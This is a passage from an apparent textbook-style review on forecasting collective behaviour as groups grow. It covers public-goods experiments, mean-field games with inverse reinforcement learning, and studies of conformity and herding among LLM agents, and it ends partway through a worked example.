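A concern for the others' total earnings would explain why contributions rise with group size at m = 0.3. But it would also make them rise at m = 0.75, where Nosenzo and colleagues found that contributions fell significantly between groups of two and groups of eight.

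The results of Isaac, Walker and Williams also allow a forecast from small groups to large ones. If people care about the sum of the others' earnings and decide whether to contribute each token by the logit rule, each additional member raises the log-odds of contributing by the same amount. Fitted to the groups of four and ten at m = 0.3, this model predicts contributions of about 79% in groups of 40 and nearly 100% in groups of 100. The actual figures were 44% and 40%. The model fits the two smallest sizes perfectly because it has two free parameters and only two rates to match. Concern for others apparently grows more slowly than the number of people who benefit, as Andreoni's gift experiments also suggested.

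The changes in contributions over the ten rounds help to explain the different directions. With m = 0.75, people in groups of every size contributed between 71% and 77% in the first round and between 19% and 31% in the last. The difference arose in the rounds between, when contributions stayed fairly stable in pairs but declined in the larger groups, fastest in groups of eight. With m = 0.3, the larger groups contributed more from the first round (52% compared with 40%), and contributions declined about equally fast in both sizes.

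Nosenzo and colleagues discuss several reasons why cooperation might break down faster in a larger group. Many people contribute only as long as others do, so a single free-rider can start the decline, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. In a pair, each person can also hope that contributing in one round will persuade the partner to contribute in the next. With seven others, one person's example has less influence. A model that finds one equilibrium for the whole game leaves out these reactions. Predicting the groups of eight from the pairs would require knowing both what people want and how they respond to what the others did in the previous round.

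## Very large populations and the mean-field approximation

In the volunteer's dilemma, a single equation gives the equilibrium for any group size, because each person makes one choice between two options. Agents who move between states over many steps are much harder to analyze. If each of 100 agents can be in any of 10 states, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. If the agents are exchangeable, only the number in each state matters, but that still leaves about 4 trillion possibilities. The multi-agent experiments by Jeon and colleagues used at most 16 agents.

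Very large populations are easier to model in one respect, because individual choices average out. If 2,000 drivers each cross a bridge with probability 25%, the share on the bridge is between 23% and 27% on 95% of mornings. A driver can treat this share as fixed and ignore who the other drivers are.

### Replacing everyone else with a distribution

A *mean-field game* replaces the other agents with a distribution μ, which gives the share of the population in each state. The reward r(s, a, μ) and the probability of the next state P(s′ | s, a, μ) can both depend on μ. With 10 states, nine numbers are enough to specify μ, however many agents there are.

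Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, define a mean-field equilibrium by two conditions. The first is that the policy π is a best response to the distribution, so that no agent could earn more by acting differently while μ stays the same. The second is that the distribution is consistent with the policy, so that a population following π produces μ:

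μ_t+1(s′) = Σ_s μ_t(s) Σ_a π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μ_t)

Suppose a city widens its bridge as its population grows, so that delays depend on the share of drivers who cross and not on their number. Crossing takes 10 minutes plus 60 minutes times that share, and the ring road takes 20 minutes. In the mean-field Nash equilibrium, one driver in six crosses the bridge, so both routes take 20 minutes and nobody has a reason to switch.

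*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the definition to boundedly rational agents. Each agent maximises its expected reward plus β times the *entropy* of its policy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which increases as the policy becomes more random. The best response is then logit choice with precision λ = 1/β, and the consistency condition stays the same. This *entropy-regularised* equilibrium is the large-population counterpart of a logit QRE. At λ = 0.2 per minute, 25.6% of drivers cross.

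The usual way to find an equilibrium is to guess a distribution, compute the best response, see what distribution that produces, and repeat. This procedure can fail. If half the drivers are on the bridge, the logit response is to cross 2% of the time, but the response to 2% is to cross 86% of the time, and the guesses keep swinging between a nearly empty bridge and a nearly full one. With noisier drivers (λ = 0.05), the guesses settle at 36%. The adversarial paper cites a general result that the procedure converges to a unique equilibrium if β is large enough compared with the rewards.

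### Fitting a reward with the distribution held fixed

In an inverse problem, each candidate reward implies a different population, and solving for the equilibrium every time would be slow. But the observer has already seen the population that the true reward produced. The adversarial method of Chen and colleagues uses this in its first two steps:

1. Estimate the distribution at each time step by counting how many of the recorded agents are in each state.
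2. Hold these estimates fixed. The problem now involves a single agent whose surroundings change on a known schedule.
3. Fit the reward by training a discriminator and a policy in turn, as in Yu and colleagues' method for small groups. The reward and the potential-shaping term can now both depend on the distribution.

The published procedure ends there, but a careful observer would add a fourth step to check consistency, putting the fitted policy into the population equation and comparing the result with the recorded distribution.

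Holding the distribution fixed treats it as independent of the reward, although it depends on the reward. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited recordings from a unique equilibrium, the simplified fitting problem still has a solution that also solves the original one.

However, a fixed distribution can hide how the reward depends on the distribution. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, simulate computer owners who decide when to remove malware. The reward is

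θ₁x + θ₂xμ_av + θ₃a

where x is the severity of the owner's own infection, μ_av is the average severity in the population, and a is 1 if the owner repairs the computer. The true values of θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are −0.1, −1 and −0.4. In equilibrium μ_av stays at 0.317, so the first two terms are always proportional, and behaviour reveals only θ₁ + 0.317θ₂ = −0.417. An owner who ignored everyone else and had θ₁ = −0.417 would act in the same way. If better antivirus software then halved the average severity, the true cost per unit of infection would fall to 0.26, but the fitted reward could still put it at 0.42.

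An observer can separate the two terms using data from populations that have different averages, or from one population whose distribution changes over time. The tasks in both papers by Chen and colleagues run for 50 steps and allow the distribution to change, so they may provide some of this variation.

### A population is not one decision-maker

*Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the whole population as a single decision-maker. Its state is the population distribution, its action is the policy that everyone follows, and its reward is the population's average reward. Single-agent methods then apply directly. Yang and colleagues fitted such a model to people moving between topics on social media, and it predicted their activity better than the alternatives tested.

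Chen and colleagues showed that this reduction works only if the agents cooperate fully. A single decision-maker would choose the *social optimum*, the policy with the highest average reward, whereas self-interested agents reach a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore finds an average reward that would make the observed behaviour socially optimal, which can differ from the average of what the individuals want.

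Suppose the drivers at the widened bridge never make mistakes, and an observer sees one in six of them cross. The observer knows that an empty bridge saves 10 minutes and wants to infer k, the delay if everyone crossed. If each driver considers only their own time, 10 − k/6 = 0 and k is 60. If a single decision-maker chooses the share m to maximise the average saving, m(10 − km), the best share is 5/k, so k is only 30. The decision-maker considers how each extra car slows down the others, so a smaller k is enough to explain why so few people cross.

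Both values of k give the same forecast for a toll, as long as the observer keeps the assumption that went with each. For example, a toll worth 2 minutes would lower the share to 13% under both. As with Merlo and Palfrey's models of voters, good forecasts therefore don't show that the inferred reward is right.

The two values of k lead to different behaviour once someone uses the reward for another purpose. A planner who believes that k is 30 thinks the current traffic is ideal. With the true k of 60, it would be best for one driver in twelve to take the bridge, and a toll worth 5 minutes would achieve this. If a company programmed self-driving cars with k = 30 and let each car serve its own passenger, the cars would keep choosing the bridge until it carried a third of all traffic, when crossing would really take 30 minutes.

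Chen and colleagues also remark that a unique equilibrium is socially optimal. The bridge is a counterexample, because its only mean-field Nash equilibrium has an average trip of 20 minutes, compared with 19 minutes and 35 seconds at the social optimum.

### Tests in simulated populations

Chen and colleagues compared their individual-level method with the population-level one on five simulated tasks, each with 100 agents. In one, firms decided whether to pay for better products, and their profits fell as the average quality in the market rose. The others involved malware, a virus, rock-paper-scissors and a choice between left and right. The demonstrators were cooperative in the virus and left–right tasks and self-interested in the rest.

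When the demonstrators were self-interested, the individual-level method came close to the true behaviour and the population-level method did worse. Both methods worked with cooperative demonstrators, but the individual-level method needed less data because a single run with 100 agents gives it 100 recordings, while the population-level method gets only one. The pattern was similar in a battle game with 64 agents on each side, in which attacking carried a smaller penalty when comrades were nearby.

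They then changed the environment. In the investment task, for instance, they made further improvement become harder at an average quality of 5 instead of 4, on a scale from 0 to 9. They measured errors by the divergence between the policies under the true and the learned rewards, summed over states and time steps. The individual-level method had an error of 0.31 in the investment task and 0.41 in the malware task, compared with 1.13 and 1.47 for the population-level method. These errors reduced the agents' rewards only slightly. In the investment task, the policies earned −35.5 and −35.9, and the best possible result was −35.1.

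In the adversarial paper, Chen and colleagues used the same five tasks with noisy demonstrators (β = 1). The table shows each method's errors in changed environments after it had learned from 100 recordings.

| Task | Adversarial method | Individual-level method | Population-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.54 |
| Virus | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
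| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 6.47 |
| Left or right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The adversarial method did best in every task, though often by a small margin. The choice of error model mattered, as it does for a single decision-maker. When the demonstrators made no mistakes, the individual-level method matched their policy slightly better in all five tasks, but the adversarial method was better in all of them with even a little noise (β = 0.1).

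A forecaster would have to use the learned reward to predict the population distribution that self-interested agents produce, and neither paper tests exactly that. In the adversarial paper, Chen and colleagues computed the new distribution from the true reward and gave it to each method, so the test measures only whether a learned reward produces the right response to a known distribution. In the earlier paper, they computed the new distribution from the learned reward, but they solved for the social optimum because it is more likely to be unique.

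### More flexible rewards

*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) allows more complicated rewards. The reward is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, each centred on one combination of state, action and distribution. In the paper's example, drivers choose between a main road and an alternative at four levels of congestion, and they take the main road 85% of the time in light traffic and 20% in heavy traffic.

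The kernel method reproduced this policy with an error of 0.10%, compared with 11.60% for a linear reward with about as many parameters. But the linear reward had separate terms for congestion and for the road, so it had to favour the same road at every level of congestion. Anahtarci and colleagues deliberately left out terms combining the two, which they note would have made a perfect fit trivial. The result shows that a reward has to be flexible enough to fit the policy, but a linear reward with the right terms would have done equally well.

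This example would also fail the consistency check. The stated distribution has 5% of drivers in heavy traffic, but after one step of the population equation the share is 7.9%, and it eventually settles at about 11%. The comparison of the two methods is still valid because both used the same distribution, but a forecast would start from the wrong population.

Alkır and colleagues extend linear and kernel rewards to agents who maximise their undiscounted average reward per step. The usual proof that the soft Bellman equation has a unique solution needs a discount factor, so it fails here. For kernel rewards, they restore the proof by assuming that, with some fixed probability, the next state is drawn from the same distribution whatever the agent's current state and action. If that probability is 20%, the remaining 80% acts as a discount factor of 0.8.

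The theory was tested on two simulated populations. In the malware example, owners always repaired their computers at a severity of 0.5 or more and never below it. The recovered policy was close to this except at exactly 0.5, where the probability of repair was 86% instead of 100%. In the second example, customers chose between two providers, and the largest error in any choice probability was 0.065.

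Both kernel examples centre all their functions on the observed distribution, which limits how the reward can vary at other distributions. In the second example, provider 1 has 70% of the customers. If the shares swapped, the immediate advantage of every action over every other would shrink by 18% under the learned reward. Under the true reward, the advantage of staying would rise from 0.29 to 0.41 for a customer who uses and prefers provider 2.

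Neither of these papers tests a changed environment, and none of the experiments described here from this literature tests a changed N. A mean-field model doesn't contain N, so testing the effect of a change in N would require simulating or observing finite groups of different sizes.

### From 20 drivers to 2,000 and back

The adversarial paper and Anahtarci and colleagues both cite proofs that a mean-field equilibrium is approximately a Nash equilibrium in a large finite group. For a single decision between two actions, the rate of approximation is easy to derive. Suppose the other N − 1 agents choose independently, and a change in the share from 0 to 1 alters any payoff by at most L, in proportion to the change. The standard deviation of the share is at most 1/(2√(N − 1)), so the expected payoff of each action is within L/(2√(N − 1)) of its mean-field value. An agent who follows the mean-field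 Nash policy can therefore gain at most

ε = L/√(N − 1)

by switching. For the bridge L is 60 minutes, so the bound is 13.8 minutes with 20 drivers and 1.3 with 2,000. A hundred times as many drivers make it about ten times smaller.

The result requires exchangeable agents, independent choices, and payoffs that depend smoothly enough on the share. In tasks with several steps, the transition probabilities must also change gradually with the distribution, and the constant can grow with the number of steps because early deviations affect later ones. The bound limits only what an agent could gain by switching, so if the game has several equilibria, a finite group may settle in a different one.

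The actual error is often much smaller than the bound. The table shows the share of drivers who cross the bridge in a logit QRE with λ = 0.2, for three ways the delay there might depend on x, the share of other drivers who cross.

| Delay on the bridge, in minutes | 20 drivers | 2,000 drivers | Mean field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60x | 25.6% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| 180x² | 27.0% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 40 if x is above 30%, otherwise 0 | 26.2% | 29.6% | No equilibrium |

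In the first row, the effects of busy and quiet mornings cancel out, so the mean-field answer is exact for any N. In the second, busy mornings add more delay than quiet ones remove, which raises the expected delay by about 2 minutes with 20 drivers and about a second with 2,000.

To go from 20 drivers to 2,000, an observer should infer the reward with the equations for a finite group and use the mean field only for the forecast. If the observer uses the mean-field equations for both steps and only the number of drivers changes, the forecast is that the share will stay at 27.0%. In the second row, this forecast is only 1.5 percentage points too low, but the inferred delay is 14% too high, and that error could matter more if something else changed too.

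To go from 2,000 drivers to 20, the observer can infer the reward with the mean-field equations and should then solve the finite game for 20. The harder problem is that the large population's share on the bridge hardly varies, almost always staying between 25% and 32% in the second row. The share in a group of 20 is outside that range on about three mornings in five, so the forecast depends on delays that the records don't cover. Going from 20 drivers to 2,000 is easier in this respect, because the small group's records include the shares that the large population will produce.

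### Where the averaging fails

The approximation relies on each agent having little influence, which isn't always true in a large population. Suppose a dispatcher chooses one route for 400 of the 2,000 drivers. If agent i controls a fraction w_i of the traffic, the share on the bridge varies as much as it would in a group of 1/Σw_i² equal agents. Here that is about 25, so in this respect the population of 2,000 behaves more like the group of 20. A traffic report that everyone hears can have a similar effect, because the drivers' choices are no longer independent.

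The mean-field approximation can also fail when people respond only to a few neighbours. If drivers care only about traffic from their own street, and ten other people live there, the share that matters to them has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. This figure is the same whether the city has 20 drivers or two million, so the approximation needs each driver to have many neighbours. A mean field suited the case Yang and colleagues studied, because social media users can all see the same ranking of popular topics. It would be less suitable for users who mostly respond to posts by a few friends.

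In the third row of the table, payoffs change abruptly. If at most 30% of drivers cross, the bridge is clear and the logit response is to cross 88% of the time. If more than 30% cross, it jams and the response is 0.2%. No share of drivers crossing equals the response it produces, so there is no mean-field equilibrium. The existence result cited in the adversarial paper requires rewards that are continuous in μ. The finite groups do have equilibria, because each driver faces only some probability of a jam. With 2,000 drivers, 29.6% cross and the bridge jams on 36% of mornings. Whether it jams on a given day depends on a variation of about twenty cars, which a mean field leaves out.

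## Whether agents respond to others in the same way as the group grows

A forecast for a larger group usually keeps the *response function* fixed, which is the probability that an agent acts a certain way given what it sees others do. If a driver crosses the bridge on 60% of mornings when half of four colleagues do, the forecaster may assume 60% again when half of 400 colleagues do. This assumption is hard to test on people, because a researcher would need many groups of every size and can't put the same person in the same situation a thousand times.

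Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the test much easier. A researcher can tell a model that 12 of 20 others chose option A, ask for its choice, and then do the same with 120 of 200. Each question can be repeated hundreds of times because the model keeps no memory of earlier questions unless the researcher supplies one. In several experiments of this kind, the response changed with the number of others, but not always in the same way.

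### How imitation can lead to two outcomes

Each extra car on the bridge makes crossing less attractive. When agents imitate each other, an option instead becomes more attractive as it gains supporters, and a small difference in how agents respond can completely change the outcome.

Suppose many agents choose between two equally good options, A and B. Let m be the share who choose A minus the share who choose B, so m is 1 if everyone chooses A, 0 if the group splits evenly and −1 if everyone chooses B. A common model of imitation is

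P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where P(m) is the probability that an agent picks A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The *majority force* β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% of the others choose A, an agent picks A 50% of the time if β is 0, 60% if β is 1 and 69% if β is 2.

This is the logit rule in another form, with log-odds of 2βm. If an agent gains Jm by choosing A and loses Jm by choosing B, where J is the value it places on agreeing with others, then β = λJ. The majority force β therefore depends on both the agent's precision λ and its preference for agreement.

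In a large group, the share who pick A will be close to P(m). The next value of m is then P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = tanh(βm), and the group has settled when

m = tanh(βm)

When m is small, tanh(βm) is about βm, so each round of choices multiplies a small majority by β. Suppose 55% of the agents start with A. If β is 0.5, the share falls to 52.5%, then 51.2%, and continues towards 50%. If β is 2, the share rises to 60%, 69% and 82%, and settles at 98%. If B had been slightly ahead at the start with β at 2, 98% would have ended up with B.

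The change comes at β = 1. An even split is the only solution below that value, but above it the even split is unstable and there are two stable outcomes, one with a majority for each option. The majority grows quickly once β passes 1, reaching 75% at β = 1.1 and 93% at β = 1.5.

Physicists used this equation for magnets long before anyone applied it to opinions. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf developed the corresponding model of human choice in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001). In their model, people's payoffs depend partly on what they expect the average person to do. There are two stable outcomes when βJ > 1, where β is their symbol for the precision. In that case, a forecaster who knows exactly how everyone responds to others still can't tell which option will win without knowing how the group started.

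### Majority force in larger groups

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) measured the majority force of ten language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Each agent saw a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and replied with the opinion it supported. The opinions were the letters k and z, which the researchers swapped at random to cancel any preference for one letter. The agents had no memory and received no reward for agreeing.

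In groups of 50, the formula fitted every model well except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities. Groups of Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, but groups of Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

For most models, β fell once the groups became large enough, in some cases to clearly below 1. A forecaster who measures a β of 1.7 in groups of 30 and assumes it stays fixed will predict that 96% of the agents in a much larger group end up on the same side. If β has fallen below 1 at that size, the group will instead split about evenly.

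Full agreement is harder still. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters on average. This is less than one if β is greater than ½ log N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations in m. When β is below the threshold, the time a group needs to reach full agreement grows exponentially with N, so in practice a large group never reaches it.

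The required β therefore rises with group size, while the actual β tends to fall. The two were equal at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so these group sizes probably don't apply to current models. Among the models tested, those with better scores on general benchmarks could agree in larger groups.

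*Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, the University of Konstanz's press release about the study, compares these limits with the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can socialise without rigid rules. The comparison is loose because the human figure concerns personal relationships, whereas the agents only had to settle on a letter.

β may fall because long lists are hard to count. De Marzo and colleagues checked this by asking the models for the most frequent letter in a sequence. For most models, accuracy changed little when the sequence grew from 51 to 501 letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 to 85% of the time even when the two letters were almost equally common, although it hardly followed majorities. Difficulty with counting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. But the sequences had no names in them, unlike the lists, so the layout of the longer lists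 could still have played a part.

If agents responded only to the share of others, β would be the same at every group size, and if they responded only to the number of others, β would grow in proportion to N. β instead fell as the group grew, so the influence of each agent must have shrunk faster than 1/N.

### When agents prefer one option

Few real choices are as neutral as the one between k and z. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore add a bias h to the formula:

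P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent who sees an even split picks A 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly divided will settle on A. But if fewer than about 28% start with A, the agents follow each other towards B until 94% choose it, even though each would usually pick A if the others were evenly divided.

This can happen only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is smaller than

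√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is 0.27 when β is 2. The researchers estimated β and h for nine models, most of them newer than those in the first study, and 100 pairs of opinions. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% started with the second opinion, almost every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", every group ended up favouring renewable energy, however it started.

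Two outcomes were possible under this formula for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested this on 20 pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of the agents on the side they were biased against. The majority generally lasted where the formula allowed it and broke down elsewhere.

A change in β as the group grows could therefore change the number of possible outcomes. At β = 2, a small group of the agents with h = 0.2 could get stuck with a majority against A. At β = 1.5, the limit on the bias is only 0.14, so these agents would always end up favouring A. If β fell from 2 to 1.5 as the group grew, a forecaster who kept it at 2 would wrongly conclude that the larger group could also get stuck.

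### How luck averages out

Group size can also matter when it doesn't change how agents respond. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a *naming game*, in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks one of two words. Both agents earn 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The prompt doesn't mention the group size, N, so the agents' responses can't depend on it.

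An agent can have 1,365 different memories. For each one, Flint and colleagues obtained the probability that a model would pick each word. They used these probabilities to simulate small populations and checked that the results agreed with those from real language models. They then simulated populations far too large to run with real models.

The experiments covered 11 pairs of words and four models. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, but it could also reverse a preference or create one where the agents had none. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memories prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". An agent makes its first choice with an empty memory, and every later choice depends on what has happened since, so the first choice can be a poor guide to where the group will end up.

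A GPT-4o agent with no memories has no preference between "White" and "African". The table shows how often groups agreed on "African".

| Group size | Agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but this luck averages out in a large group, where a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome instead. In groups of 10, 72% choose "African", but this share does not carry over to groups of 1,000, even though the agents respond in exactly the same way.

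Flint and colleagues also derived a mean-field equation for the share of agents with each memory. It predicts a single outcome from a given start, so it describes only populations large enough that chance doesn't affect the outcome. The minimum size ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Large Llama populations are an exception for two word pairs, because they stopped reaching agreement.

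### Adding up influences or averaging them

The majority-following formula uses the average opinion, whereas *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) adds up the opinions of an agent's contacts. The study covered about 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents, that discussed a maths question or a political statement for eight rounds. A network determined who exchanged messages with whom and whether each connection was friendly or unfriendly. In the paper's model, the log-odds of an agent's next opinion are the sum of its contacts' opinions, with different weights for friends and opponents, plus a term for the agent's own leaning.

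El and colleagues fitted this rule to some of the questions and tested it on others. On their scale, always predicting no change would score 50%. In predicting the next round, the rule scored 75% to 86%, compared with 54% to 74% for a rule in which the group's average opinion influences everyone. When the rule gave friends and opponents the same weight, some of its scores were close to 50%. The fitted rule also worked on kinds of networks that weren't used to fit it, although its errors accumulated when it predicted all eight rounds from the start.

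The fit also suggested that agents who got a maths question right had more influence than those who got it wrong, so counting opinions alone can miss part of what agents respond to.

When every agent has the same number of contacts, a model that uses the average of contacts' choices can fit the data as well as one that uses their sum, but their forecasts differ when agents have more contacts. Suppose an agent picks A 69% of the time when 12 of its 20 contacts do. If 120 of 200 contacts pick A, the average-based model still forecasts 69%, but the sum is ten times as large, so the sum-based model forecasts 99.97%. If the majority's influence on the agent halves as the group grows, the correct forecast is 60%.

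El and colleagues also tested groups of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rule scored 82% on political statements and 80% on maths questions. The same kind of rule can therefore describe a larger group, but because the models were different too, the results don't show that a rule fitted to 32 agents would work for 64.

### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) settled, for one task, how agents' responses depend on the proportion and number of others who support something. Each agent has to decide whether to share a political post on social media. The prompt states the post and says that m of the k accounts the agent follows support it. Baumann and Starnini ran the prompt 200 times on Mistral 7B for every combination of m and k, with k from 1 to 155, which took about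 two million queries for each of the four posts. The response f(m, k) is the proportion of positive answers.

Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the proportion of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 6 or 7 of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts did so once between 12 and 18 had.

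Baumann and Starnini note that this agrees with the earlier finding that majority-following depends on group size. But the two changes are different. When 20 of 100 contacts have shared, the majority has not, so a weaker majority force could only raise the probability of sharing towards 50%, not to 94%. In the formula with a bias, h must also have increased with the number of contacts. There is no reason to expect a correction estimated for one task to work for the other.

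The next step was to predict how far a post would spread. A few agents share it at the start, and the others decide each time another of their contacts shares. An agent who has seen m contacts share has therefore had m chances, and the probability that it has shared by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if the probability is 10% at the first chance, 20% at the second and 30% at the third, the agent will have shared by the third with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. To get from one agent to the network, let ρ be the fraction who share at the start and q the probability that a randomly chosen contact ends up sharing. Then

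q = ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ_k w_k Σ_m B(m; k − 1, q) F(m, k)

where w_k is the probability that a contact has k contacts of its own, and B is the binomial probability that m of the other k − 1 share. Starting with q = 0 and applying the equation repeatedly gives the point at which the post stops spreading.

The researchers compared these predictions with simulations in which the language model made every decision for 1,000 agents. Two networks were random, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but about one in nine had ten or more. The measured responses predicted the spread well on all three networks, including how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to spread widely. Two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

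This success is unsurprising because the agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k. The failures of simpler responses are more informative. Baumann and Starnini tried replacing f(m, k) with an average over all values of k, so that only the fraction of contacts who had shared the post mattered. They also tried giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts, applied either to that fraction or to the number who had shared. The table shows the results for the third network. An error of 19 points means that the predicted final share of agents differed from the full response's prediction by 19 percentage points on average.

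| Post | Agents who must share at the start for half to end up sharing | Error, averaged response | Error, response with 155 contacts, by share | Error, response with 155 contacts, by number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 6% | 19 | 19 | 65 |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 13% | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| "The police should be defunded." | 10% | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 4% | 15 | 15 | 70 |

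With the averaged response, every post spreads widely on this network when no more than 1% of agents share it at the start. The average gives each number of contacts equal weight, so it mostly describes the few agents with many contacts, who act once a smaller fraction of their contacts have acted. Weighting the average by how common each number is reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With the response of the best-connected agents, a post spreads from almost any start if the forecaster uses the fraction of contacts they need, but hardly spreads if the forecaster uses the number.

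The averaged response can also underestimate the spread, as it did by a wide margin for the post about guns on the network with two contacts per agent. An agent with three contacts shared that post 82% of the time after one of them had, but the averaged response gave 45%. Baumann and Starnini found that even on the same network, responses that depended about equally strongly on the number of contacts could produce errors that differed by a factor of two. They conclude that a forecaster has to measure this dependence and can't correct for it afterwards.

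The relevant size here is the number of contacts each agent has, which need not grow with the population. If a network grows from 1,000 to a million agents and each still follows ten accounts, the measured responses cover the new network, but they may not if each agent follows a hundred. The researchers measured responses at every number of contacts that occurred, so the experiment doesn't test extrapolation to larger numbers. They also used only one small model and one prompt.

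Baumann and Starnini cite mixed evidence about people. The share of a person's contacts who had to adopt Skype before that person did appears not to depend on how many contacts the person had. But on Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to pass on any particular message, because they had more messages to attend to.

### Following the crowd to a popular song

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures of herding to language models and to people. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people listened to unfamiliar songs and decided which to download. The original researchers ran several separate copies of the same music market. In some, people could see how often others had downloaded each song, and early luck then strongly affected which songs became popular.

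Hashemi and colleagues repeated this with 13 language models and 48 new songs. One at a time, agents picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents saw nothing about earlier choices. Eight populations of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had, and another eight saw these counts with the songs sorted by popularity.

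They measured how far the distribution of recommendations moved from the one agents produced on their own. With counts alone, it moved on average about nine times as far as in the human experiment, and with sorted lists about four times as far. The differences between models were large. With sorted lists, GPT-5's distribution moved about as far as in the human experiment, while Gemma 3 4B's moved more than eight times as far. Models that reason before answering were generally less affected, as were models with higher scores on a general benchmark.

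Each population grows from one agent to 720, so the experiment also shows how collective choices change with group size. In 15 of 16 human populations, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. The language models showed no consistent correction. With sorted lists, their average change was close to zero, and the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than independent appeal did for all 13 models. Early data would therefore have been a good guide to the larger group of agents, but a forecaster who applied the same method to people would have missed the correction.

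The comparison with humans is only approximate, because people listened to the songs and could try as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs, the herding weakened but the main differences between models remained. They say only a human experiment with the same design could rule out the differences in setup as the explanation.

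### From responses back to rewards

These researchers all measured responses, which are a kind of policy, and none of them inferred a reward. A forecaster can use a measured response without knowing what the agents want, as long as the agents in the new group face situations that the measurements covered.

An agent's reasons for following others matter when conditions change. It may recommend a popular song because it treats popularity as evidence of quality, because it values agreement for its own sake, or because its training text contains so many examples of people following a crowd that it continues the pattern. Telling agents that the first hundred recommendations were random should weaken the herding if they treat popularity as evidence, but make little difference if they value agreement for its own sake. Hashemi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in all its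 written reasoning, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right.

The majority force, β = λJ, could likewise fall either because agents choose less precisely (lower λ) or because they care less about agreeing (lower J). A bonus for choosing B could separate the two explanations, as a toll can for drivers, because its effect on the log-odds would shrink only if λ had fallen. This assumes that agents want the bonus equally in groups of every size.

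Knowing the payoffs would also not be enough to predict which word a group will choose in the naming game, because both words earn the same number of points. With "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with nearly the same individual tendencies, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents came to agree on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". The models differ in how they respond to the same history of meetings.

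## Populations whose members differ

Most of the forecasts so far used the same payoffs for every member of a group. Real colleagues want different things, and an observer who treats their pooled choices as those of one typical person can get even the sign of their average preference wrong.

In an invented example, an office offers its staff a shuttle to the station. It saves 40% of them 5 minutes compared with their usual route and costs the other 60% 2 minutes, so on average it saves 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 minutes. With a precision λ of 1 per minute, the people who gain take it 99% of the time and those who lose take it 12% of the time. The shuttle's share of all trips is

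0.4 × 0.993 + 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.469

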